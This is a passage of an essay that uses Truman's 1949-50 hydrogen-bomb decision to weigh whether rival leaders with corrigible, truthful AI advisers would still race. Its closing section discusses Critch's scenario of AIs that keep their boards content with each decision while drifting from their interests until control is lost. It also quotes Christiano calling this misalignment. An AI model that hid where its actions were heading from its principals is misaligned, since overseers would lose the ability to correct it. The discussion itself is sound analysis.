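# Nuclear arms decisions made under race pressure, and what they show about rivals advised by loyal AI

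## What the nuclear record is asked to show about AI advisers

The United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear weapons for some four decades, and people who study AI governance now read that history for clues about how states would behave in a race to build powerful AI. One question is whether rival leaders would still race if each had an AI that told the truth and did what the leader asked. Some AI researchers expect that they would not, because leaders who saw the danger clearly would look for a way out. Others expect the race to continue, perhaps faster. Neither view can be tested directly, but American presidents made their decisions about the bomb with advice from able and mostly loyal experts, and much of what those experts wrote survives.

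### An AI that leaves the aims to its user

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it helps the people it works for, keeps them informed, and lets them correct it or shut it down. Early discussion often dealt with narrow behavior, such as whether a machine would let people switch it off. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Corrigibility* (2017), used the word much more broadly. He wanted AI systems that would help him work out whether he had built the right AI and fix any mistakes, stay informed about its behavior, make better decisions and clarify his preferences, acquire resources and remain in effective control of them, and make sure that his AI systems continued to do all this. In his account, a corrigible system turns off because its overseer wants it to, so it needs no special machinery to accept the off switch.

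The companion idea is *intent alignment*. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined it as "A is trying to do what H wants it to do," where A is the AI and H its human operator. His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what the boss wants. Such an assistant can misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or buy apples while mistakenly thinking the boss prefers them to oranges, and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano also explicitly set aside the problem of working out which thing is right.

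Economists use the word *principal* for the person or body that an agent serves, such as a president advised by a scientist or an AI. *Faithful assistance*, from either kind of adviser, is honest, competent help that serves the principal's aims and leaves the decision to the principal. A corrigible AI therefore does not choose the aims. If a leader still wants a weapon after hearing the case against it, the AI will help build it.

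Two kinds of help on Christiano's list can conflict when a state has a rival. Help in making better decisions might lead its leader to see that a race is a trap, but help in acquiring resources and keeping control of them is exactly what a racing state wants, and the rival's AI gives the rival the same help. A reader of *Corrigibility* raised a related worry that if humans can always override their AI, a foreign government can trust the AI's promises only as far as it trusts the humans. Christiano replied that making binding agreements and delegating to an AI are separate problems. People could bind themselves first and then hand the work to a corrigible AI, but they would need some means of binding themselves, which corrigibility alone does not supply.

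### Why historians' evidence bears on the question

To learn what good advice is worth, we need cases in which the advisers were loyal and right, because these can show a leader deciding badly despite good advice. A bad decision by a badly advised leader tells us little about this. The early nuclear years contain several possible cases. Historians can compare a memorandum with the policy that followed and with what the Soviet Union was actually doing, then judge the advice and the policy separately. There is no comparable archive for leaders with AI advisers.

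Research on AI governance already draws often on nuclear history. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that use the analogy and sorts them into four groups: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these groups is about the value of advice to leaders, but the review touches on it, for instance in Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside organizations. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology while the bomb was a single class of weapon, that AI work is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of it. Hatz accepts these differences but answers that many uses of the analogy do not depend on close likeness. Researchers also learn something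 when they find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI and work out why.

The argument about advisers depends on leaders being in a similar position in both cases, where a few people who fear a rival decide how to use what their experts tell them. The bombs and AI systems themselves can differ a great deal.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

A fission bomb releases energy by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms, either uranium-235 or plutonium. A fusion bomb, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, releases energy by joining the nuclei of light atoms. It needs a fission explosion to set it off and can be far more powerful. Only fission bombs existed throughout the period described here. The fusion bomb was a proposal that insiders called the Super, and the fight over whether to build it came in the winter of 1949 to 1950.

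The United States tested the first fission bomb on July 16, 1945, dropped two on Japan in August, and remained the only country with the weapon for four years. Presidents had warning that this monopoly would not last. Many scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, argued that there was no secret to keep. Known physics showed that a bomb was possible, and according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Proliferation* history, the hard part was engineering, which any modern industrial state could eventually manage. Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed Harry Truman on April 25, 1945, thirteen days after Truman became president. Stimson's *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) said that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city, that no other nation could match it for some years, and that the country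 could not expect to hold this position indefinitely.

Experts disagreed about how long the American head start would last. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science for the government, thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said twenty. *The Franck Report* (1945), a warning that the physicist James Franck and a group of other project scientists sent to the War Department in June 1945, estimated that other nations would need three or four years to catch up, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011). It also predicted that without an international agreement the race would be on "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the weapon. Once a country chooses to show the world that a bomb works,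 nobody can undo the main effects of that choice.

| Forecaster | When | Date implied for a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Late 1944 | 1947 to 1948 |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | About 1965 |
| *The Franck Report* | June 1945 | 1948 to 1949 |
| Stimson, in his *Memorandum to President Truman* (1945) | September 1945 | 1949 to 1965 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | 1948 and 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 possible |

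The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on August 29, 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. William Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers on the episode for the National Security Archive, reports that filters on an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris on September 3. It was the detection system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. On September 20, three weeks after the explosion, CIA analysts issued a paper repeating that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the news of the test on September 23.

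The scientists' short forecasts look good beside that, but they had some luck, because Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project saved Moscow perhaps a year or two. The CIA erred because, Burr writes, its estimating office failed to consider reports from the agency's own clandestine officers on the production in East Germany of purified calcium, a material used in making uranium metal. Truman therefore had both excellent and poor advice on the same question, from people who were all trying to serve him.

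### Race pressure and the security dilemma

*Race pressure* is the belief that a rival will gain a dangerous lead if one's own side waits. This belief predates the bomb. While pressing for a full atomic partnership during the war, Winston Churchill told Bush that Germany or Russia might get the weapon first and use it for blackmail unless Britain and the United States worked together.

On September 11, 1945, Stimson sent Truman a memorandum arguing that if the Americans and British kept the bomb to themselves, the Soviets would almost certainly begin "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character." He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen their distrust. Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, go directly to Moscow and offer to stop work on the bomb if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. He suggested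 that it might also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others. He admitted the risk that the Soviets would start producing bombs a little sooner, but he cared less about whether they took four years or twenty to get the bomb than about whether they would be willing partners once they had it.

Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, backed the plan later that month. In his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, he added that the best-qualified scientists thought that a war fought with the bombs an arms race would produce "may well mean the end of civilization."

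The political scientist John Herz named this kind of trap the *security dilemma* in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, published in January 1950. Herz described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. When one group gathers power to protect itself from attack, the others become less secure and prepare for the worst in turn. This can happen between two rival states even if neither wants anything beyond safety.

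Scholars still dispute whether the Cold War was a security dilemma. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Robert Jervis (2001) pointed out that behavior alone cannot settle the question, since fear and ambition can produce the same hostile acts. The archives would have to show that each side feared the other, saw its own arms as defensive, and would have welcomed ways to reduce tensions. Some historians argue instead that ideology drove the Soviet Union to expand, and others say much the same of the United States. Jervis also described a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but cannot achieve it because of technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding ideas of safety.

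What a truthful adviser could do depends on the cause of the conflict. If mistrust is the whole problem, accurate knowledge of the other side's motives would remove much of the conflict. If the rival is expansionist, that knowledge would give a leader better grounds for arming. In a deep dilemma, both leaders could know the truth about each other and still be unable to escape it.

### The inference, step by step

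Writers who cite the nuclear record against the hope placed in loyal AI reason roughly like this:

1. The advice was good.
2. The leader heard it.
3. The leader raced anyway.
4. So good advice is not enough to stop a race, and leaders with AI advisers could race too.

People attack this chain at every link, and the events of 1944 and 1945 already show where.

"Good" in the opening claim can mean accurate about the facts or right about what to do. Stimson, a loyal adviser, gave Truman nearly opposite advice within two months. At Potsdam in July 1945 he told Truman to go slowly on international control and to consider how the atomic monopoly might be used to change the Soviet state. By September he had decided that any demand for such change would backfire. According to Department of Energy historians, Truman apparently took the July advice to heart when he told Stalin as little as possible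 about the bomb. Stalin already knew of it from his spies. The debate over whether the United States could safely have held back from the Super is also about whether the advice to hold back was good. So is much of the debate over races that began from false beliefs about a rival, where the experts themselves were sometimes the source of the error.

Advice also has to reach the leader it is meant for. Bush and Conant wrote a plan to give an international body free access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world, but neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded it to Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt signed an agreement with Churchill in September 1944 to keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy" and showed it to none of his advisers. Truman took office unaware of the agreement. Project officials were so angry at the Franck group that they inked out sentences in every copy of its report. Stimson's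 memoranda did reach the president. In the 1949 announcement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, Truman recalled his earlier statement that scientists were almost unanimous that the essential theory behind the bomb was already widely known. He had also said there was substantial agreement that foreign research could in time catch up with American theoretical knowledge. The announcement was meant to reassure the public, so it is better evidence of what he had heard than of how much weight he gave it. The main factual dispute over his decision to build the Super is what he heard about it and how long he listened.

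American policy after 1945 was mixed, which complicates the claim that leaders raced despite good advice. A committee of senior officials had tentatively recommended keeping nuclear superiority while also seeking agreements with Moscow, and in 1946 Washington put the Baruch Plan for international control before the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Later leaders limited some weapons and built others, so counting only the weapons they built makes it look as if advice always failed. A leader who raced after good advice might also have raced harder without it, so the fact that leaders raced doesn't show that the advice had no effect.

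The last step of the argument applies the nuclear record to AI. One clear case of a well-advised leader who raced would refute the claim that good advice always prevents a race. It would not show how often advice fails, or whether an AI would do better than the experts of the 1940s, for example by knowing more about the rival or earning more trust. AI researchers who expect truthful advisers to keep leaders from racing mostly dispute this step from human experts to AI. Those who expect races to continue even with loyal AI reply that the problem is the rivals' incentives, which an adviser may describe perfectly and still be unable to change.

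## How Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet test on September 23, 1949, and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb 130 days later, on January 31, 1950. Many of the letters and memoranda his advisers wrote in between survive, along with diaries and later interviews, so historians can trace most of the advice to Truman and see which ideas never reached him.

Before the Soviet test, the Super was a minor project. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all. Even Edward Teller, who was one of the three and its most persistent champion, put it last on a list of topics for a weapons meeting in August 1949. Nobody knew how to build one, and Truman had probably never directly considered whether to try.

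### The call for a "quantum jump"

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the country's nuclear weapons, had five members. On October 5 one of them, Lewis Strauss, wrote to the others that it was time for "a quantum jump in our planning." He wanted an intensive effort on the Super, with as much talent and money as the first atomic bomb had taken, if necessary. Strauss showed his memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He also sent it to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman a few days later. The president heard the case for the Super well before his scientific advisers met to consider it. Strauss later wrote in a *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he believed this memorandum had started the whole debate.

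The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez had already told McMahon, over lunch on October 10, that the Soviets might be ahead on the Super. They reasoned that Moscow would struggle to match American output of fission bombs, so it had every incentive to pursue the Super first. They added that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements the bomb would use. They were guessing from motive and ability, and had no report of an actual Soviet program. A week later McMahon wrote to the Commission that there was "reason to fear" the Soviets had given the Super top priority.

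### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

At Strauss's request, the Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee (GAC), nine scientists and engineers chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the GAC's advice on technical matters had almost always been decisive. The Commission asked the GAC whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether a Super would be worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty.

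Some members had not made up their minds when they met on the last weekend of October. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to James Conant, the president of Harvard, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon." He worried that the country would come to see it as the way to save the peace. On the Saturday, David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, noted in his diary that Conant was flatly against the Super on moral grounds. He wrote that Isidor Rabi, one of the country's leading physicists, was completely on the other side, and that Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, thought the country had to explore it. By Sunday all eight members present had come out against a high-priority effort. Lilienthal thought that without Conant the result might well have been different.

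The General Advisory Committee (1949) supported continued arming. In the first part of its report, dated October 30, it urged the Commission to study new plants for producing more fissionable material, and not to reject projects merely because they were expensive. It asked for more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. It strongly favored the "booster," a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel, if tests planned for 1951 went well.

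The members described the Super as a weapon in which a fission bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, with help from tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. They thought only a full test could show whether a design would work, but they still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Deuterium was cheap, so once the designers had solved ignition, they could make the bomb as large as a plane or ship could carry. The members expected the weapon to devastate hundreds of square miles, but they were not sure whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs.

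The eight agreed that it would be wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort, and hoped the world could somehow avoid the weapon. They split over what the United States should promise. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it. They argued that the Super might become a weapon of genocide, that building one would not deter the Soviets from doing the same, and that the United States could retaliate with its existing fission bombs if the Soviets ever used a Super. They wrote that the country could set an example by holding back, and so limit "the totality of war."

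Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light," but they wanted the president to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. They thought such a pledge might work without inspectors because American instruments could very probably detect a test by another power. The main report, which Oppenheimer signed, said more plainly than their annex that the American commitment would depend on the Soviet response.

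Galison and Bernstein point out that the two groups disagreed without explaining why. The majority thought America would be safe without the Super even if the Soviets had one, while a conditional pledge implied that America would then need it. Neither group argued much for its answer, so the advice gave the White House little help in judging what would happen if the Soviets went ahead. The members also didn't explain why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and then turned against it just as others demanded a faster effort.

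The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer on October 14 that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but had "been unable to come to the conclusion that we should not" make one. He said later that he had chosen conciliatory words in the hope of persuading Oppenheimer. Some members may have seen the letter before the meeting. The eight who attended reached agreement on October 30, but the GAC as a whole was not unanimous.

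### The Commission splits

The commissioners were divided too. On November 9, Lilienthal sent Truman their joint memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). In it, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth recommended against developing the Super "at this time." Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, proposed first using the prospect of the Super to reopen talks with Moscow through secret channels. If the talks failed or could not be held soon, they favored building it, provided the Defense Department agreed.

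All five signed a list of technical premises, which included the same better than even chance of success and a probable minimum of three years. They thought the Soviets could probably develop a Super in about the time the Americans would need, and that the United States would detect the first Soviet test. They also told Truman that by 1956 the Super might not let America destroy a much larger area in retaliation than it could by continuing to produce fission bombs.

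In his separate statement, Smyth argued that a decision against the Super "is more easily reversed than a one to go ahead full speed." He doubted that even the wisest people could predict events, so he wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed. He was therefore asking less of Truman than the GAC majority, which held that the Super should never be produced. The memorandum obscured this difference by listing the six GAC members as supporters of the milder statement that the three commissioners wanted from Truman, although Lilienthal did attach the full GAC report.

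### The case for building

Supporters of the Super responded quickly. On November 21, McMahon sent Truman a letter of some 5,000 words, written with help from his aide William Borden. *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* addresses the opponents' arguments one by one. McMahon argued that if the Super would do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and that if it was a wholly new order of destruction, its military value had to be decisive. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He warned that if the Soviets got the Super first, catastrophe was "all but certain." He also noted that some of the scientists who had correctly predicted an early Soviet fission bomb were now saying a Soviet Super might be a decade away.

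McMahon calculated that a Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would equal about 143 fission bombs. Lee DuBridge, a GAC member and the president of Caltech, did a similar sum for Lilienthal in December. The area a bomb destroys grows only as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousandfold gain in energy means a hundredfold gain in area. DuBridge thought that about thirty fission bombs would do the same job against any real target. Building one Super would use the material and reactor time for eight of them. After allowing for other costs, he judged the Super two to three times cheaper for each unit of area destroyed. DuBridge opposed the Super, but he still found that it had some advantage, though a much smaller one than McMahon had calculated.

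On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defense that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviets to have the Super while the Americans did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. The Chiefs called it imperative to find out whether the weapon was feasible, but they did not ask for a crash program. Their ideas about using it were less developed. Their chairman, Omar Bradley, had told the GAC in October that the Super's chief value was psychological. In November the head of the Pentagon's atomic liaison committee admitted that military analysts had still not thought deeply about how they would use one.

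By the end of November, Truman's advisers had offered him more than a choice between yes and no:

| Who | On the Super | Asked of Moscow | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six GAC members | Never produce it | Nothing | Public statement |
| Fermi and Rabi | Hold back if others do | A pledge, with tests detected from afar | Public statement |
| Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Not at this time | No condition, though Smyth wanted new talks | Public statement |
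| Dean and Strauss | Build it if talks fail or cannot happen soon | Controls on weapons of mass destruction | Secret talks, then an announcement |
| McMahon | All-out effort | An enforceable control plan | Speech to the United Nations |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out if it works | Nothing | Highest secrecy |

### Acheson and the committee of three

On November 19 Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. Lilienthal was against the Super and Johnson was for it, which left Acheson with the deciding voice. The three met only twice. The first session, on December 22, was so heated that Acheson decided to go back and forth between the other two to work out a recommendation they could all agree on.

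Acheson took the case against the hydrogen bomb seriously and talked with both Oppenheimer and Conant. Like them, he had at first been depressed by the prospect of a new arms race, but he could not accept the claim that American restraint might lead to Soviet restraint. An assistant remembered him asking, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Bundy thought neither scientist ever gave a solid reason to hope for Soviet restraint. Acheson's staff agreed that they had to assume the Soviets were going ahead. Acheson concluded that the United States must make a major effort to find out whether the weapon would work, and recognized that a successful test would probably lead straight to production.

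Truman also had political reasons. He believed that more military power would help diplomacy. Critics already blamed him for "losing" China to the communists, and Galison and Bernstein suggest that he may not have wanted to be accused of leaving the country weak.

On January 13, while Acheson was still looking for agreement, the Joint Chiefs produced a longer paper answering the GAC. They denied any intention of destroying large cities as an end in itself and called it folly to argue in war that one weapon was more immoral than another. Johnson sent the paper straight to Truman, although the president had set up the committee of three to weigh such views against others. By January 19 Truman was saying that the paper "made a lot of sense." He told Acheson that he hoped for an early report because public discussion was spreading.

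Acheson then prepared a draft that recommended going ahead. One paragraph left the decision on producing the weapon for later, but he removed it to satisfy Johnson. For Lilienthal he added a call for a general review of American military and foreign policy. Lilienthal had hoped this review would come first and delay any decision, but it came afterwards and became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Bundy calls the canonical statement of unremitting cold war.

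### Seven minutes on January 31

The three men met for the second time on January 31, 1950. They agreed to recommend pursuing a project costing $100 million to $200 million, at least as far as a test. Johnson had an appointment with Truman at 12:30 and suggested they take the report along. Lilienthal recorded that Johnson was worried about pressure from Congress and did not want to lose any time.

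The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman liked Lilienthal but cut short his speech of regret, and approved the recommendation without reading the supporting analysis. The best-known version of what he said comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, R. Gordon Arneson. In it Truman asks, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nods, and he replies that in that case "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." Bundy, who quotes this version, thinks Arneson probably heard it from Acheson almost immediately after the meeting.

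Galison and Bernstein draw on the diary of Lilienthal, who was in the room, for their account of that day, but they leave out the exchange about the Russians. They put more weight on Truman's own inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson's analysis, and they regard the outcome as virtually inevitable by then. The two accounts are compatible, though in Arneson's the answer to one question settles the matter. Truman's remark of January 19 suggests that he had largely made up his mind twelve days before the meeting, and the commissioners had already answered his question in November, when they told him that the Soviets probably could do it.

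Truman's public statement was calmer than either version. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had directed the Commission to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested saying that the work would continue, possibly to protect the Commission from accusations that it had neglected the hydrogen bomb. The next morning's *New York Times* announced that Truman had ordered the bomb built.

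### The order of March

The January decision left open how large the program would be. The pressure soon increased with the news that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos during the war and attended a 1946 conference there on the Super, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Truman heard of the confession on February 1, the day after his decision. Oppenheimer doubted that the Soviets had gained much, since Los Alamos had known so little about how to make a Super. He told officials that the Soviets were "marvelous indeed" if they had made any advances on what Fuchs gave them.

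Few of the others were reassured. On March 10 Truman secretly approved preparations for producing the weapon without waiting to learn whether scientists could make it. He did so partly because of Fuchs and partly because of a bleak new military assessment of what bombing with fission weapons could achieve. The order virtually committed the country to mass production if the Super worked. In a poll that month, 68 percent of Americans favored seeking international control before going ahead, up from about half at the end of January, although more than 60 percent thought the attempt would fail.

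### Where the process went wrong

Secrecy was a large part of what went wrong. Acheson asked George Kennan, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff, among others, for advice on the Super. Kennan never knew how many fission bombs the United States had or expected to have, or how powerful they were, and he never asked. These figures mattered because the GAC's military case against the Super rested on the claim that the existing stockpile was enough. Kennan opposed the Super on broader strategic and moral grounds, but the paper developing his case reached Acheson only after Truman had decided.

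The GAC and the Commission had both asked Truman to explain the basic facts to the public, and the commissioners had warned him that otherwise people would argue from leaks and guesswork. McMahon wanted an open debate too. But after a senator mentioned the Super on television on November 1 and the *Washington Post* picked up the story later that month, Truman barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing it in public. In January, when the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop wrote about the secret deliberations, he called them "lying scoundrels." McMahon told him that a Democrat on the Joint Committee was threatening to speak out on the floor of Congress unless he approved the project. Truman wanted to act before public debate could force him to, so he decided before the staff work was finished.

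The rule of silence restrained the bomb's opponents more than its supporters. Members of the GAC went home after their October meeting, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to others. Strauss, Lawrence and Teller kept lobbying McMahon and the Pentagon. Rabi accused the bomb's scientific supporters of defying the rules. Galison and Bernstein think the supporters would have replied that Oppenheimer lobbied too, that he had official channels they lacked, and that they never broke secrecy. Lilienthal was in poor shape to lead the opposition. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Commission, describe him as "exhausted and wounded" after a summer of congressional hearings on charges of "incredible mismanagement."

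The staff who served the committee of three did little to widen the range of options. Truman's naval aide had suggested a working group that included Kennan, Oppenheimer, Conant and the Air Force general Lauris Norstad, but the officials who did the work were less eminent and less independent. Pentagon representatives kept quiet until their superiors had cleared a common position. The Commission's staff asked how the military would use the Super but got answers slowly. State Department officials held back until they knew what Acheson wanted. None of them studied whether the United States could propose a ban on testing the weapon.

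Bundy's main complaint is that nobody presented such an alternative to the president. The documents support him in part. In its memorandum, the Commission told Truman in one sentence that two GAC members would renounce the Super only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same, and elsewhere that it expected to detect a first Soviet test. Nobody put these points together to explain to him that an agreement might not need inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because neither country could be sure of its weapon without testing it and each would probably notice the other's test. There is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to say more.

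The fullest discussion of the pledge in Truman's mail was McMahon's attack on it. He called it "a mere paper pledge" and said it would abandon three years of insistence on inspection. He granted that the blast of a Super could probably be detected, but he had heard that its fusion fuel would leave no trace on distant instruments. In any case, he wrote, there was little use in learning that the Soviets were close to a Super if the United States was too far behind to catch up. Truman therefore read more about what was wrong with the proposal than about how it would work. He did receive Dean and Strauss's plan for a secret approach to Moscow along with the reasons for it, but he did not try that either.

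Oppenheimer understood the Fermi and Rabi proposal but may have thought it hopeless. That autumn he warned Kennan that any plan less strict than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much dissent inside the government to be approved in time. Bundy also suspects that Oppenheimer's disgust with his opponents' lobbying pushed him toward a flat refusal, which was easier for officials like Acheson to dismiss. Bundy still thinks Truman chose correctly on the issue as his advisers framed it, though whether a different proposal would have restrained the Soviets is a separate dispute.

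### How far "hasty," "loyal" and "irreversible" fit

The four months before Truman's decision are better described as narrow than as hasty, though the last twelve days were both. People who cite the decision as a warning often call it hasty, and the seven minutes, the unread analysis and the rush to get ahead of the newspapers support the word. But Truman had received the commissioners' memorandum almost twelve weeks earlier, and long letters from both camps before the end of November. The GAC produced its own report in a weekend. His advisers had time to examine a test ban or a secret approach to Moscow, but they used most of it arguing for and against the bomb.

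Many of the advisers were loyal, in the sense that they assisted Truman faithfully. The commissioners told him explicitly that the choice was his. Lilienthal joined a recommendation he disliked. When he told the GAC on the afternoon of January 31 that Truman had decided and that they were all under orders to keep silent, some asked whether they should resign, and he urged them not to. There is also evidence against loyalty. Strauss took his case outside the Commission before his colleagues had considered it, and the military departments protected their own positions. Conant had his own strategy to promote. He wanted conscription and stronger conventional forces, and feared that the Super would distract the country from them. McMahon, as a senator, owed the president no obedience. After the decision, the director of Los Alamos complained that the GAC's lack of enthusiasm was making it hard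 to recruit physicists.

None of this shows that the opponents of the Super were trying to mislead Truman, but they served him less well than they could have because their arguments were incomplete. Loyal advisers also gave Truman opposing advice. Strauss and Oppenheimer both wanted to keep the country safe but disagreed about whether the Super would do so.

Smyth's remark gives the best reason for calling the decision irreversible. The United States could have refused in January and changed its mind in June, but a program, once under way, would gather money, staff and supporters. The men who drafted the recommendation knew this, and a passage from their paper, reproduced in *NSC 68*, raises the question of whether a program to determine feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" that would follow a successful test. The January order also went beyond pure research. Foster, then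 acting secretary of defense, recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had directed that work on the necessary ordnance and on the aircraft or other carriers proceed at the same time.

Formally, though, Truman could still have stopped. He had promised to continue only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, and the United States had not yet demonstrated a bomb, which it could not have taken back. As late as 1952, Vannevar Bush was privately urging Acheson to help block the first full test, but Acheson thought the program by then had too much technical success and political support to stop. In January 1950 it had only the political support. Truman's order that March to prepare for production added to the commitment while the physicists still had no workable design.

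## The view that truthful AI advisers would keep leaders from racing

Truman's advisers gave him moral, military and diplomatic reasons not to build the Super, but none told him that building it would probably kill him. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI arms races since 2011, thinks leaders may one day hear that about AI from their own AI advisers, and that they would probably stop. He made this argument in the comments on a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the post's stories, competition pushes everyone to give up control, and humanity dies out because of AI without any single person or machine being the cause.

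### Self-interest at the top

Shulman first considered who holds power. By his figures, the United States had an economy of more than $20 trillion and China one of more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had more than $40 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. He pointed out that governments this strong already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

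Suppose each rival government has a superintelligent adviser, an AI far more capable than any human expert, that is aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming catastrophe. Shulman expects the adviser to warn the government about war and about havens where anyone could build AI without regulation. It would warn top leaders that either could kill them along with everyone else. Advisers would also help each government find and suppress any domestic company that tried to use AI to overthrow it.

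Internationally, only a handful of governments would have to agree on a slowdown, and they could force it on everyone else. They are few enough to bargain with each other, and so far ahead of smaller rivals that they could accept much slower or more expensive AI for the sake of safety and still stay in front. Self-interest would be enough to motivate them. Shulman compared this motive to the one that kept the nuclear powers from destroying each other, and contrasted it with ideal climate policy, which asks governments to make sacrifices for the rest of the world.

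Shulman conceded that even with aligned advisers, the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks," although he thought they likely wouldn't. He argued more firmly that competition among Critch's companies is dangerous mainly because it tempts people to give badly aligned AI too much freedom, so reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Truman's decision on the Super does not refute either claim. It is at most one example of the outcome Shulman conceded was possible, and the dispute is over how often to expect that outcome.

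Another participant tried to describe a war that nobody wants and no AI intends. In this scenario, leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are good at them, the systems sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats, and the fighting then moves too fast for anyone to step in. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much to such incompetent systems. He said an AI that powerful should be giving its leaders calibrated forecasts of the disaster, meaning that events it rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. The other participant answered that leaders might see an AI excel at many things and assume it excels at strategy too, just as governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before.

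### Why silence would count as misalignment

Paul Christiano, who defined intent alignment, objected to Critch's stories for a different reason. In Critch's account of how companies lose control, a board tells the AI running its firm to stop checking in because the meetings slow the firm down. Other boards do the same. Each AI keeps its board satisfied with each decision, while the companies gradually stop serving people and finally use up what humans need to live.

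Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain to the board where this was going. He called it "a paradigm example of being misaligned" to keep a principal happy with each decision while drifting away from what the principal really wants. The AIs in the story know of a course that would be much better for the people they serve, but they don't take it.

He also thought that looking after people would cost too little for competition to rule it out. If everyone else saves 99 percent of their income and one group saves only 95 percent, he estimated, the group's share of the world will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case. But these figures apply to slow economic competition, and a cautious state could lose much more in a military race. Shulman and Armstrong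 (2011) argued that once AI speeds up research enough, a state that is only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind.

Christiano's argument rules out an adviser that sees disaster coming and keeps quiet, but not one that gives a full warning, loses the argument and then does as its principal asks, which is roughly what Lilienthal did in January 1950. In Critch's story, too, the AI may warn the board, and the board tells it to carry on. Christiano agreed that an aligned system does not automatically succeed at bargaining with others.

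### Why leaders might listen, and agree

In an interview that 80,000 Hours released in July 2024, Shulman responded to the objection that people often ignore good advice. He said leaders' own allies or subordinates could build the AI adviser, or at least audit it, so leaders would not have to trust outsiders. The adviser could also forecast the things leaders care about most, such as their chances of reelection.

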